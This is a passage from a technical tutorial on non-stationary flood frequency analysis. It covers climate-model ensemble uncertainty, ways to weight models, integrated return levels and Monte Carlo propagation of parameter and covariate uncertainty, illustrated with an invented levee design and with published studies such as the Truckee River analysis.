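Internal variability hardly changes in absolute size, but its share of the total uncertainty falls quickly because model and scenario uncertainty grow. Scenarios matter little at first because different emission paths take decades to produce different temperatures. The shares differ between CMIP5 and CMIP6 because CMIP6 models have a wider range of responses to greenhouse gases and their scenarios diverge from 2015 rather than 2006. The shares therefore depend partly on how researchers set up the experiment.

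For regional rainfall, by contrast, internal variability is the main source of uncertainty almost everywhere in the first decade and is still important in the fourth, especially outside the tropics. The scenario matters little in most places throughout the century. For winter rainfall near Seattle, internal variability accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty even at the end of the century. In the Sahel, its share in the first half of the century ranges from about 40% to 80%, depending on which model is used to estimate internal variability. Curve fitting is also most misleading for model spread in rainfall. In the fourth decade, model spread makes up 59% of the total uncertainty when estimated by curve fitting in CMIP5 and CMIP6, but 34% in the large ensembles.

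The engineer has fixed the scenario, so she sets $S$ aside, leaving $M$ and $I$. (Whether scenarios can have probabilities is disputed.) For temperature in the 2050s, the CMIP6 shares imply that model spread, $M$, is nearly 90% of what remains.

These published shares also understate the internal variability in her flood model's rainfall input, because they describe ten-year averages and the model takes a separate figure for every year. For global temperature, Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability in the models typically had a standard deviation of 0.12 °C for single years and 0.05 °C for ten-year averages, which makes the variance nearly six times larger for single years. Yearly rainfall over a single basin is much noisier than global temperature.

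### Why an ensemble is not a random sample

A set of 37 climate models can't safely be treated as 37 independent draws from a distribution centred on the truth. Hawkins and Sutton, for example, call their set an "ensemble of opportunity". They chose its 15 models only because runs existed for all three of their scenarios, not to cover the plausible range.

Models also share code, and centres build new models from old ones, so their errors are related. Suppose that each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. Then

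$$\text{error variance of the average of } N \text{ models}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N},\qquad \text{expected spread}=\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

where the spread is the sample variance between models. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the average of 37 models is only as accurate as the average of about three independent ones. The variance between the models also shows only 70% of the variance of their errors, because an error common to all of them creates no differences. Hawkins and Sutton suggest treating their estimates as lower limits for related reasons. *Probabilistic regional and seasonal predictions of twenty-first century temperature and precipitation*, a working paper from the Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy, also argues that existing methods understate uncertainty because they explore model error too little.

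Some CMIP6 models also probably warm too much. Climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from 1.8 to 5.7 °C across the CMIP6 models in Scafetta's summary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, as Deutschlandfunk's *Worst-Case-Szenarien* reports. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather says in Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* that about 20% of the CMIP6 models have a climate sensitivity of 5 °C or above. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, CMIP6 models have on average warmed about 25% more than observed over the past 55 years.

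### Ways to weight the models

Equal weighting requires no judgement about individual models, but if too many models project too much warming, so will their average. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC stopped treating the CMIP6 projections of global temperature as equally plausible. It instead produced "assessed" warming ranges that draw on ancient climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of physical processes (Lange, 2022, *Too Hot To Be True*). Hausfather and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, urged other researchers to follow the IPCC's approach.

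An analyst whose covariate is global temperature can use an assessed range of warming. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, gives such ranges for the new emission paths, using a simple climate model with 841 sets of parameters calibrated to the IPCC's assessment. If governments keep their 2025 policies, the median warming in 2100 is 2.9 °C above pre-industrial levels, with a 5–95% range of 2.2 to 3.9 °C. The range extends further above the median than below it. A log-normal distribution with median 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.17 on the log scale reproduces it closely, and the analyst can use this as the distribution for the covariate.

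The assessed ranges describe global temperature, so they do not directly help the engineer, who needs rainfall projections. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* acknowledges this gap for rainfall and for daily or monthly extremes. One solution is to keep only models whose transient response, the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled, is consistent with other evidence. Skeptical Science reports that this reproduces the IPCC's projections and retains most of the models.

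Another approach is to express rainfall as a function of global warming and take the warming from the assessed range. Hot models can then still contribute, because a model that warms too fast may give a realistic change in rainfall per degree. Lehner and colleagues found that uncertainty in global rainfall was almost identical in CMIP5 and CMIP6 once they compared the models at the same level of warming. This did not hold for every variable. For temperature over the British Isles, CMIP6 models still differed from one another slightly more than CMIP5 models did.

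Performance weighting keeps every model but gives more weight to those that match the past. Hawkins and Sutton used

$$w_m=\frac{1}{x_{\text{obs}}+|x_m-x_{\text{obs}}|},$$

where $x_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed past warming and $x_m$ the model's. The penalty is mild: a model that warmed twice as much as the real world still gets half the weight of a perfect one. They found that the weights made little difference to their results. In CMIP6, where past and future warming are more closely correlated across models (0.79, against 0.53 in CMIP5), Lehner and colleagues found that a similar formula narrowed the model spread more.

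Stricter schemes reduce a model's weight exponentially as its error grows, and some also divide the weight by the number of near-copies the model has in the ensemble. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) uses the same kind of averaging on climate models that Wong used on tail models, and derives a full predictive distribution for future temperature.

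All of these methods depend on which observations the analyst chooses. Lehner and colleagues used the warming trend from 1981 to 2014. Deutschlandfunk reports that warming has nearly doubled in pace since 2010, to about 0.36 °C per decade. Weights based on a more recent period would probably penalize the hot models less, though natural fluctuations also affect a trend over so few years. Excluding hot models altogether would leave out the climates in which the levee is most likely to fail. The IPCC's range for climate sensitivity extends to 5 °C, so such climates are unlikely but possible.

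### What the newest models add

CMIP7 will not replace the older ensembles for a while, because its first submissions come from too few models to estimate $M$. Its data system was ready to accept output on 4 June 2026, according to CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026). By 16 November, scientists could discuss sea-surface temperature trends from those submissions in a seminar, EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026).

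The new round will also change what $M$ means. In earlier rounds, every model was given the same future concentrations of carbon dioxide. Many CMIP7 models will be given emissions instead, and will calculate how much carbon dioxide the oceans and land absorb. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) presents this as a better representation of uncertainty in the Earth system. The range of warming under a given scenario may therefore widen even if the models' physics has improved.

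Dingley and colleagues say that CMIP has asked centres to run the highest and the very lowest scenarios first, so that regional downscaling groups can start early. An engineer who needs local rainfall projections under current policies will probably have to wait longer.

### A small invented ensemble

Suppose five climate models project the change in the basin's average rainfall by the 2070s under one scenario, measured in standard deviations of yearly rainfall, as in the flood model. Observed past warming is 0.6 °C, and models D and E share most of their code.

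| Model | Runs | Past warming | Rainfall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 °C | +0.2 |
| B | 3 | 0.6 °C | +0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 °C | +0.5 |
| D | 5 | 0.9 °C | +1.1 |
| E | 10 | 1.0 °C | +1.3 |

With the weights $W_m$ scaled to sum to 1, the mean change is $\bar f=\sum W_m f_m$ and the model spread is the square root of $\sum W_m(f_m-\bar f)^2$.

| Weighting | Mean change | Model spread |
|---|---|---|
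| Every run equal | +1.02 | 0.38 |
| Every model equal | +0.70 | 0.42 |
| Hawkins and Sutton's formula | +0.63 | 0.40 |
| D and E count as one model | +0.58 | 0.38 |
| D and E excluded | +0.37 | 0.12 |

The mean nearly triples from the bottom row to the top. The spread hardly changes until she excludes the hot models, and then it falls by more than two-thirds. The 0.12 is not good evidence of precision, because it comes from three models selected for their past warming.

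With its link coefficients of 20 and 0.1, the flood model from the previous sections gives a 100-year flood of 289 cubic metres per second for a rainfall change of +0.37 and 314 for a change of +1.02. The choice of weights moves the estimate by 25, about half the standard error of 47 that comes from fitting only 50 floods. The choice could matter more with a stronger link or a covariate further outside its past range.

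The weights also have little effect on the spread of rainfall in any single year. Yearly variation has a standard deviation of 1 by definition, and adding the model spread raises it to between 1.01 and 1.09, depending on the row she chooses. With global temperature as the covariate, the model spread is larger than the yearly variation. The range of 2.2 to 3.9 °C corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 °C, compared with about 0.12 °C for natural variation from year to year.

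She should therefore keep the two parts separate when she writes down her distribution:

$$x(t)=\bar x+\Delta+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\bar x$ is the past average, $\Delta$ is the unknown change in the basin's average rainfall and $\varepsilon_t$ is the natural departure in year $t$. When she simulates the levee's future, she draws $\Delta$ once for each simulated future, with the weights she has chosen, and draws a new $\varepsilon_t$ for every year.

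## Combining the two uncertainties in one estimate

The engineer now has a distribution for rainfall in the 2070s and a flood model with errors in its fitted parameters. The town needs a single levee height, so she has to average over both uncertainties, and the height she gets depends on what she averages and in what order.

### From conditional to integrated estimates

Write $F(y\mid x;\theta)$ for the probability that the year's largest flow stays at or below $y$ when the covariate is $x$. A conditional estimate comes from this distribution at one chosen $x$. To remove the dependence on $x$, Faulkner and colleagues average the distribution over the values that the covariate takes in the period of interest, which have density $f(x)$:

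$$F(y;\theta)=\int F(y\mid x;\theta)\,f(x)\,dx$$

The integrated estimate for an exceedance probability $p$ is the flow $y_p$ that satisfies $F(y_p;\theta)=1-p$. Eastoe and Tawn introduced the idea in a 2009 study of surface ozone and called it the marginal return level.

The equation has no closed-form solution, so the analyst has to search for $y_p$. The Environment Agency describes how in its guidance for practitioners. The analyst guesses a flow and, for each year on record, uses the fitted model to find the chance of exceeding that flow given that year's rainfall. The analyst then averages those chances and adjusts the guess until the average is 1%.

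In the engineer's example, the flow with a 1% chance of being exceeded in an average year is 275 cubic metres per second. The chance of exceeding 275 is 0.4% in a year one standard deviation drier and 2.1% in a year one standard deviation wetter. Wet years therefore add more to the risk than dry years take away, and the chance over all years of the present climate is 1.3%. The flow with a 1% chance of being exceeded over all those years is 288.

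For the 2070s, she can use the equally weighted five-model ensemble, which gave a rainfall change of +0.70 with a model spread of 0.42.

| Climate | 1% flow in an average year (conditional) | 1% flow over all years (integrated) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 275 | 288 |
| 2070s, one emission scenario | 302 | 317 |

The two figures for the 2070s differ by 15. Disagreement between the climate models accounts for about 2 of that. The rest comes from ordinary variation between wet and dry years, which would remain even if all five models agreed.

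The density $f(x)$ can be estimated from different years than the flood record. Rain gauges often have longer records than river gauges, which give a better estimate of how rainfall varies. If the model also includes the calendar year, the analyst can fix the year and average over rainfall alone. Faulkner and colleagues call the result a single-year integrated estimate. For the last year of the record, it gives roughly today's flood odds.

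### Integrated estimates at 375 gauges

A physical covariate improved the fit at 97% of English and Welsh gauges. At 61% of all gauges the best model had a physical covariate and no trend over time, and at 36% it had both. Faulkner and colleagues then compared each non-stationary estimate with the ordinary stationary one. The median ratio was close to 1, so at a typical gauge the non-stationary model hardly changed the estimate. But for the flow with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, the ratio at individual gauges ranged from 0.54 to nearly 7.

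At one of their gauges, on the River Leven at Leven Bridge, the largest flood in 48 years was 125 cubic metres per second. The stationary model gives a 38% chance of a flood at least that large in 48 years, and the non-stationary model gives just under 80%. These are equivalent to about 1% and 3% a year, so a 100-year flood under the stationary model is roughly a 30-year flood under the non-stationary one. The non-stationary estimates also have much wider confidence limits.

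A ratio far from 1 can have two causes. If the model has a time trend, the integrated estimate refers to the end of the record, and the river may have changed by then. If the model has no trend, the two estimates describe the same river over the same years, but they can still differ because an average of many GEV distributions is not itself a GEV distribution, as *Implications of Modeling Seasonal Differences in the Extremal Dependence of Rainfall Maxima* notes for estimates pooled over parameter values. A large gap at a gauge without a trend in its model is therefore a reason to distrust at least one of the fits, and is not evidence about climate change.

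### Averaging over a future climate

The integral is mathematically the same with a projected $f(x)$ as with a historical one, but Faulkner and colleagues warn that the result is valid only if the covariates give a "complete causal description" of the change in floods. The Environment Agency's guidance to engineers is not to use a projected $f(x)$, because annual rainfall is not the only way climate change affects rivers.

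The English and Welsh data give some support to this caution. Before fitting, Faulkner and colleagues removed the linear trend from each physical covariate, so that any trend in floods would show up in the time term. At the gauges where the best model had both a time term and a covariate, they refitted it with the covariate as measured, trend included, and no time term. If changes in rainfall explained the changes in floods, this simpler model should have done better, but at most of these gauges it did not.

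They also show how to measure what the covariate leaves unexplained. Let the location be $\alpha_0+\alpha_1t+\alpha_2(x_t-\gamma t)$, where $\gamma$ is the trend in the covariate. Rearranged, it is

$$\alpha_0+(\alpha_1-\gamma\alpha_2)\,t+\alpha_2x_t.$$

$(\alpha_1-\gamma\alpha_2)$ is the trend in floods that remains after allowing for the trend in rainfall. Suppose floods rise by 0.5 cubic metres per second a year, rainfall rises by 0.01 standard deviations a year, and the link coefficient $\gamma$ is 20. Rainfall then explains 0.2 of the 0.5, leaving 0.3. If that remaining trend continued, a projection for 45 years ahead that used rainfall alone would be about 14 cubic metres per second too low, but nobody knows whether it will continue.

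The case is stronger on the coast, because a higher mean sea level raises every storm tide. In *Non-stationarity in Esbjerg sea-level return levels*, Thejll, Guttorp and colleagues (2019) made the GEV location parameter for the Danish port of Esbjerg depend on mean sea level, and used CMIP5 climate models to project that level with its uncertainty. From simulated yearly maxima for 2100, they estimated a median 100-year maximum of 6.5 m above present mean sea level.

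River engineers can get around the causal problem in two ways. They can estimate today's flood statistically and then apply a standard climate allowance, as the Environment Agency advises, or they can simulate the missing processes. Byun and Hamlet (2020), in *A risk-based analytical framework for quantifying non-stationary flood risks*, ran downscaled climate projections through a hydrological model and fitted a separate distribution of extremes for each future year. The weather generator that Vorogushyn describes for the EGU goes further. The simulation itself determines the mix of flood types, such as floods from snowmelt or from long rain on wet soil, so nobody has to choose a covariate for them. With either approach, the uncertainty in the climate projection still has to be carried through to the flood estimate.

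### The Monte Carlo calculation

Faulkner and colleagues replace $\theta$ with its best estimate before they average over the covariate. To also include parameter uncertainty, the engineer can use a Monte Carlo calculation, which approximates the integrals by averaging over many random draws.

1. Draw one set of parameters $\theta^{(j)}$, either from the Bayesian posterior or from the refits of a bootstrap.
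2. Draw one future for the covariate, which gives a change in average rainfall $\Delta^{(j)}$ and a path $x_1^{(j)},\dots,x_n^{(j)}$ over the life of the levee.
3. For a trial height $z$, compute the exceedance probability in every year of that future, $p_t^{(j)}(z)=1-F(z\mid x_t^{(j)};\theta^{(j)})$.
4. Combine the years into the chance of at least one overtopping, $R^{(j)}(z)=1-\prod_t\left(1-p_t^{(j)}(z)\right)$.
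5. Repeat thousands of times and average the $p_t^{(j)}$ or the $R^{(j)}$ over the draws.
6. Change $z$ and reuse the same draws until the average meets the target, such as 1% in a given year or 10% over the levee's life.

*An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes*, an entry in a data-analysis contest, uses the same method for a single period. For each posterior draw of the parameters, it resamples the observed covariates and solves for the level. After a poor ranking, the team gave more prior weight to the models with higher return levels, because the contest penalised underestimates more heavily. An engineer has the same incentive, since a levee that is too low usually costs more than one that is too high. She should account for that cost when choosing the height, not when weighting the models, because otherwise the stated 1% would no longer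 be her actual estimate of the probability.

Instead of averaging probabilities, she can draw a flood for every simulated year and count those above a given height. Byun and Hamlet do this and call the resulting collection a super ensemble. She can read a design height from it as a quantile. The method is simple, but noisy for rare events. With 10,000 simulated years and a true chance of about 1%, she would count around 100 floods, give or take 10. Averaging the calculated probabilities over 10,000 draws typically cuts that error to around a tenth of its size.

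She can use the same draws to show a spread instead of an average by solving for the 100-year flood separately in each draw and reporting the middle 90% of the resulting thousands of return levels. Faulkner and colleagues compute their confidence limits similarly, with a bootstrap that resamples the covariates and simulates new floods. They warn that some refits fail to converge.

Averaging over the parameters usually gives a higher flood level than plugging in their best estimates. *A Bayesian spatial hierarchical model for extreme precipitation in Great Britain* finds that the averaged 10,000-year rainfall, which it calls the predictive return level, is slightly higher than the posterior mean of the 10,000-year rainfall. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* explains that this tends to happen because, far out in the tail, the probability of staying below a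 level is a strongly curved function of the parameters and cannot exceed 1. For example, a 1% chance of flooding can fall by at most one percentage point if the true parameters make floods less likely than estimated, but it can rise by much more if they make floods more likely.

A designer who has to build one levee can use the predictive figure, because it includes all the uncertainty she has described. She needs the spread to judge whether ten more years of data would change her mind.

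### How the errors multiply

In the flood model the covariate enters through a product, the link coefficient times the covariate. Both factors are uncertain. Let the link coefficient be $B=b+\beta$ and the covariate $X=x+\chi$, where $b$ and $x$ are the means and $\beta$ and $\chi$ are independent errors with mean zero. Then

$$BX=bx+b\chi+x\beta+\beta\chi.$$

The three error terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

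$$\operatorname{Var}(BX)=b^2\operatorname{Var}(X)+x^2\operatorname{Var}(B)+\operatorname{Var}(B)\operatorname{Var}(X).$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the covariate, scaled by the strength of the link. The second is the extrapolation error in the link coefficient. The third combines the two and would be zero if either factor were known exactly. This result requires the two factors to be independent, but not normally distributed. Independence is a fair assumption when the link comes from a river record and the forecast from climate models, but a poor one when an analyst estimates both from the same few years.

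Dividing the variance by $b^2x^2$ gives the relative variance, $r_B^2+r_X^2+r_B^2r_X^2$, where $r_B$ and $r_X$ are the errors as fractions of the means. The last term, which represents the compounding, contributes 2% of the total when each error is 20% of its mean and a third when each error is as large as its mean.

### A worked flood

This example uses an invented river with a weaker link to rainfall than the engineer's, and the covariate affects only the location. The location is $100+10x$, with $x$ again in standard deviations of past yearly rainfall, the scale is 30 and the shape is 0.1. Average rainfall is forecast to be 2.5 above its past value, give or take 0.8. This is much wetter than the ensemble forecast, and was chosen so that the covariate could noticeably affect the result. The standard errors are 5 for the constant in the location, 4 for the link coefficient, 3 for the scale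 and 0.1 for the shape, close to what 50 years of data would give.

At $x=2.5$ the location is 125 and the 100-year flood is

$$z=125+\frac{30}{0.1}\left[\left(-\ln 0.99\right)^{-0.1}-1\right]\approx125+30\times5.84\approx300.$$

To see how much each error contributes, multiply it by the change in the 100-year flood per unit of that parameter.

| Source | Error | Flood change per unit | Effect on the 100-year flood |
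|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in the location | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Link coefficient | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Scale | 3 | 5.84 | 18 |
| Shape | 0.1 | 434 | 43 |
| **All parameters** | | | **48** |
| **Covariate** | 0.8 | 10 | **8** |
| Compounding of link and covariate | 4 × 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
| **Everything** | | | **49** |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squared effects, so uncertainty in the covariate raises it only from 48 to 49 and accounts for under 3% of the variance. The calculation ignores correlations between the fitted parameters. For a real GEV fit, including them would usually change the 48 somewhat without changing the ranking of the sources by size.

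For the flow exceeded in half of all years, the parameter error is only about 11, while uncertainty in the covariate still contributes 8, about a third of the variance. The relative size of the climate and statistical errors therefore depends on which flood is being estimated.

The covariate error equals the parameter error when $0.8\,b=48$, which requires a link coefficient near 60. With that coefficient, rainfall would explain nearly two-thirds of the variance of yearly maximum floods in the past record, compared with about 17% for the engineer's coefficient of 20 and about 5% for the coefficient of 10. The covariate error therefore dominates the uncertainty in the 100-year flood estimate only if the covariate predicted past floods very well or its forecast error is several times larger than 0.8, as it can be when the covariate is moving well outside its past range.

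The Monte Carlo average for this river gives a 100-year flood of just over 310, compared with 300 from the best estimates. The averaged yearly chance of a flood above 300 is about 1.25%. Nearly all of the increase comes from uncertainty in the parameters, since fixing the rainfall at exactly 2.5 would lower the flood estimate by only about 1.

### When frequency grows exponentially with the covariate

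Here the covariate error is small enough to be harmless. It can do far more damage in models of event frequency, where analysts commonly let the logarithm of the yearly rate depend on the covariate in a straight line. The Poisson rate in a threshold model can take this form, and so can a count of AI incidents. Suppose the rate is $\lambda=\exp(a+bx)$ and that $x$ has a normal distribution with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$. The average rate is

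$$\operatorname{E}[\lambda]=\exp\left(a+b\bar x\right)\exp\left(\tfrac12b^2s^2\right).$$

The second factor is always greater than 1, so a forecaster who uses only the covariate's central value underestimates the expected number of events.

Hunter (2012), in *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise*, made this effect the basis of a design rule. He used the Gumbel distribution, the GEV with a shape of zero, in which the frequency of exceeding a given height is exponential in sea level. An uncertain rise with mean $\Delta z$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the expected number of floods by

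$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta z}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is now the Gumbel scale. To keep the expected number of floods where it was, a planner must raise the sea wall by $\Delta z+\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$.

Hunter fitted $\lambda$ at 198 tide gauges around the world, and a typical value is about 0.1 m. With a projected rise of 0.542 m by 2100 and a standard deviation of 0.168 m, the average allowance is 0.686 m, 26% more than the projected rise. Without the extra 14 cm, a wall at a typical gauge would let through more than four times as many floods as planned, on average over the possible futures.

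Averaging over the uncertain covariate has a large effect for sea level and a tiny one for the river. The effect depends on the square of the ratio between how far the uncertain covariate can shift the distribution and the width of the distribution's tail. That ratio is about 1.7 for sea level at a typical gauge and about 0.17 for the river in the worked example, where averaging raises the chance of the 100-year flood by less than 2%.

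The allowance also depends on the upper tail of the covariate forecast. For a second projection, a rise of 1.0 m with firm limits of 0 and 2 m, Hunter used a distribution that falls smoothly to zero at those limits, and got an average allowance of 1.44 m. His formula for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would give about 1.67 m, which is higher mostly because that distribution gives some weight to rises he considered physically implausible. The Met Office has adopted the method in its *Hunter-style Sea-Level Rise Allowances* for the UK. These start in 2040 because the method leaves out short-lived natural variations, which may matter more before then.

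Hunter's $\lambda$ is fixed. When the link coefficient is uncertain too, with mean $\bar b$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the average over both is

$$\operatorname{E}\left[e^{BX}\right]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\tau^2s^2}}\exp\left(\frac{\bar b\bar x+\tfrac12\left(\bar b^2s^2+\bar x^2\tau^2\right)}{1-\tau^2s^2}\right),\qquad \tau s<1,$$

for independent normal errors. When $\tau s$ reaches 1, the average is infinite. Take a covariate forecast of 2.5 ± 0.8 again, and a coefficient of 1, so that each unit of the covariate multiplies the frequency by 2.7.

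| How the analyst treats the errors | Expected frequency relative to $x=0$ |
|---|---|
| Best estimates of both | 12 |
| Covariate uncertain, coefficient known | 17 |
| Both uncertain, coefficient 1 ± 0.5 | 79 |
| Both uncertain, coefficient 1 ± 1 | about 25 million |
| Both uncertain, coefficient 1 ± 1.25 | infinite |

Uncertainty about a coefficient cannot make a real river or technology produce 25 million times as many disasters. The figure comes from draws in which the coefficient and the covariate are both far above their means, where the exponential relationship no longer holds. The problem is easy to miss in a simulation, because the average of 10,000 draws is finite even when the true mean is infinite. The analyst can check by running ten times as many draws. If the average keeps climbing, a few extreme draws are producing it.

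She can cap the frequency, put limits on the covariate as Hunter did, or use a prior that rules out absurd coefficients. Each is a judgement about the far tail, and that judgement almost completely determines the answer in the fourth row of the table. Reporting the median alongside the mean at least shows the reader how far apart they are.

### One future for all the years

The Monte Carlo procedure draws $\Delta$ and $\theta$ once per simulated future because the levee will be exposed to only one climate. Redrawing them every year would give the correct average risk for each year but the wrong risk over the levee's lifetime.

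Suppose the yearly chance of overtopping is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability, and stays the same for 30 years. The chance of at least one overtopping is 26% in the first case and 79% in the second, so the overall chance is 52%. Averaging the two yearly chances first gives 3% a year and 60% over 30 years. That figure would be correct if the covariate varied independently from year to year, so that each year's chance was equally likely to be 1% or 5%.

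So shared uncertainty makes the chance of at least one flood lower than the figure calculated from the average yearly chance. The expected number of floods is 0.9 either way, but in the shared case they are concentrated in the bad future, which will often have several, while the good future usually has none.

This difference led Hunter to prefer keeping the expected number of floods constant. He considered two equally likely futures, one with a 10% chance of at least one flood and the other with a 90% chance, which makes the overall chance 50%. If floods came at a single known rate, a 50% chance would correspond to 0.69 expected floods, but the two futures average 1.20. A planner who holds the chance of at least one flood at its old level could therefore accept many more floods than she intended. Hunter's rule also has a weakness, because the expected number exploded in the exponential model,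 whereas the chance of at least one flood can never exceed 100%. A planner should see both measures when they differ greatly.

Because the uncertainty is shared across years, the town can also learn from experience. If the first year brings an overtopping, the 5% case becomes five times as likely as the 1% case, and the chance for the second year rises from 3% to 4.3%. If ten years pass without one, the chance for the next year falls from 3% to 2.6%. If the yearly chance were instead drawn at random each year, neither record would change the estimate.

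If a national agency manages 100 similar levees that depend on the same climate, it should expect either about 26 or about 79 of them to overtop within 30 years, depending on how the climate changes. It can almost rule out a total near the combined estimate of 52.

### A shape that changes with the covariate

Nearly all the models so far keep the shape parameter constant. If it varies with the covariate, different covariate values give different tail weights, and the heaviest tail dominates the estimates of rare events. Suppose two futures are equally likely, both with a location of 100 and a scale of 30, but one has a shape of 0.1 and the other 0.3.

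| Return period | Flood if shape is 0.1 | Flood if shape is 0.3 | Integrated estimate | Share of the chance from shape 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 275 | 398 | 338 | about 85% |
| 1,000 years | 399 | 794 | 648 | over 98% |
| 10,000 years | 554 | 1,585 | 1,287 | over 99% |

The integrated 1,000-year flood is almost exactly the 500-year flood of the heavy-tailed future. The other future affects the estimate only through its 50% probability. If the probability of the heavy-tailed future fell from 50% to 25%, it would still dominate the estimate, and the integrated 1,000-year flood would be close to that future's 250-year flood.

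Ordinary parameter uncertainty produces a milder version of the same effect. In the worked river example, fewer than a quarter of the draws have a shape above 0.175, but they account for nearly half of the averaged chance of exceeding 300.

An analyst who looks only at the median can miss the risk in the upper tail. In an earlier version of Wong's study of storm surges at Norfolk, *An Integration and Assessment of Covariates of Nonstationary Storm Surge Statistical Behavior* (2018), the model with a varying shape parameter had the widest range but a lower median than the stationary model. A planner comparing only medians would have found it the most reassuring model, even though its upper tail held the largest surges.

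The Environment Agency's software does not let the shape parameter vary with a covariate, because the error in estimating the shape is already too large. This keeps a badly estimated trend from dominating the forecast, but it also assumes that the shape will stay the same even if, for example, short summer cloudbursts replace long winter rain as the main cause of the largest floods. A 50-year record is too short to test that assumption well. An engineer who lets the shape vary should find the return period beyond which the heaviest-tailed futures contribute most of the risk, and look for evidence beyond her own gauge that such futures are possible.

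## Which uncertainty dominates in published flood studies

For the 100-year flood on the invented river in the previous section, the covariate forecast contributed under 3% of the variance, and error in the fitted parameters contributed almost all the rest. Hydrologists, however, widely assume that disagreement between climate models is the largest source of error in a flood projection. Meresa, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainties and their interaction in flood hazard assessment with climate change*, cite a 2014 paper by Addor and colleagues that reported general agreement on this point, but for river discharge. Most discharge is ordinary flow, which a 50-year record determines quite well.

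To find which uncertainty dominates for a real river, an analyst would vary the fitted parameters and the projected covariate in the same calculation and measure how much each changes the estimate of the same flood. Researchers rarely do this. Some feed projected covariates into a fitted statistical model, as the engineer does, but leave its coefficients fixed. Others run a hydrological model on projected weather and fit a new distribution to the floods it produces, which can make sampling error look like disagreement between climate models.

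### The Truckee River

Condon and colleagues measured both kinds of spread on one river, but in separate calculations. They fitted the GEV to the logarithms of 300 simulated monthly maximum flows, six for each winter from 1950 to 1999. Letting the location and scale depend on the month's rainfall and temperature lowered the AIC at Reno from 1,017 to 832, a very large improvement for four extra parameters.

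The study followed a flood of 1,065 cubic metres per second, which the river reached at Reno on 2 January 1997 after warm rain fell on a snowpack about 180% of its normal size. Engineers there use it as the design flood.

The risks were all calculated with the same fitted coefficients, so their spread comes only from differences among the 234 projections. At both gauges, the median risk in each half-century lay outside the interquartile range for the previous half-century, so the projected change was large compared with the typical disagreement between projections.

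Condon and colleagues then sorted the results by emission pathway. The ten-year flood risk showed no clear trend from the lowest pathway to the highest, and projections varied more within a single pathway than between pathways. They attribute this to differences between climate models and between the models' starting conditions, and they caution that it is not a general finding. The comparison shows that the choice of pathway matters little on this river, but it leaves out the error in the tail model.

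To estimate that error, they refitted the model to each projection's version of 1950–1999, which gave them 234 sets of coefficients. They then used each set with the observed weather of those years to calculate the return period of the 1,065 flood. The original coefficients make it a 45-year flood, while the middle half of the refitted sets gave return periods from 28 to 247 years. If the yearly chance were constant, the chance of at least one such flood in ten years would be 20% for a return period of 45 years, 30% for 28 years and 4% for 247 years.

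This range mixes parameter uncertainty with other errors. The simulated histories differ partly because weather is random, and to that extent each refit works like a bootstrap draw. They also differ because climate models have different faults. The bias correction matched each model's monthly totals and averages to the observations, and the analysts then had to reconstruct daily weather from monthly values. Condon and colleagues acknowledge that the range includes errors from the climate simulations and the downscaling.

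For one of the two coefficients that link weather to the location parameter, at least three-quarters of the refits at each gauge fell below the estimate from observed weather. In a parametric bootstrap, they would scatter around that estimate. The simulated histories may therefore have a weaker link between weather and floods than the real history, although the original estimate could also have been high by chance.

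The 28-to-247 range also cannot be compared directly with the spread of the projections, because it describes a return period under past weather, while the projections give the chance of a flood over a future span of years. Condon and colleagues did not run the projected weather through the refitted coefficients, so no single result includes both sources of uncertainty.

Their ensemble would allow a cleaner split between sampling error and differences among climate models. The 234 projections come from only 37 models, so many models have several runs. Runs of one model differ only by chance, so the scatter of their refitted coefficients would estimate sampling error. The differences between the models' averages would then show the climate models' contribution. Runs that differ only in emission pathway would not help, because the CMIP5 pathways diverge in 2006 and such runs share the same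 simulated 1950–1999.

Other results from the Truckee suggest that the error in the tail model is large. Condon and colleagues also used a different method to fit another stationary distribution, the log-Pearson type III that US federal guidelines prescribed, to the same floods. This changed the risk by 10–20%, about as much as it changes in their projections between 1950–1999 and 2000–2050. Their model also gives the 1,065 flood a higher chance at Farad than at Reno, even though Reno is downstream and two small tributaries join the river in between. The cause is the fitted shape parameter, which is −0.18 at Farad and −0.28 at Reno, although flows at the two gauges have very similar distributions. Condon and colleagues conclude that the relative increase in risk is more trustworthy than the absolute risk.

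The link is also imperfect. The 1997 flood came on January 2, and much of the rain and snowmelt behind it came in December. Because the model uses only January's weather, it underestimated this flood, which defines the design standard. Condon and colleagues argue that this matters little for projections, since the model only has to produce floods of the right size in some month. But pairing a flood with the wrong month's rain can also distort the model's coefficients.

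### More studies with projected covariates

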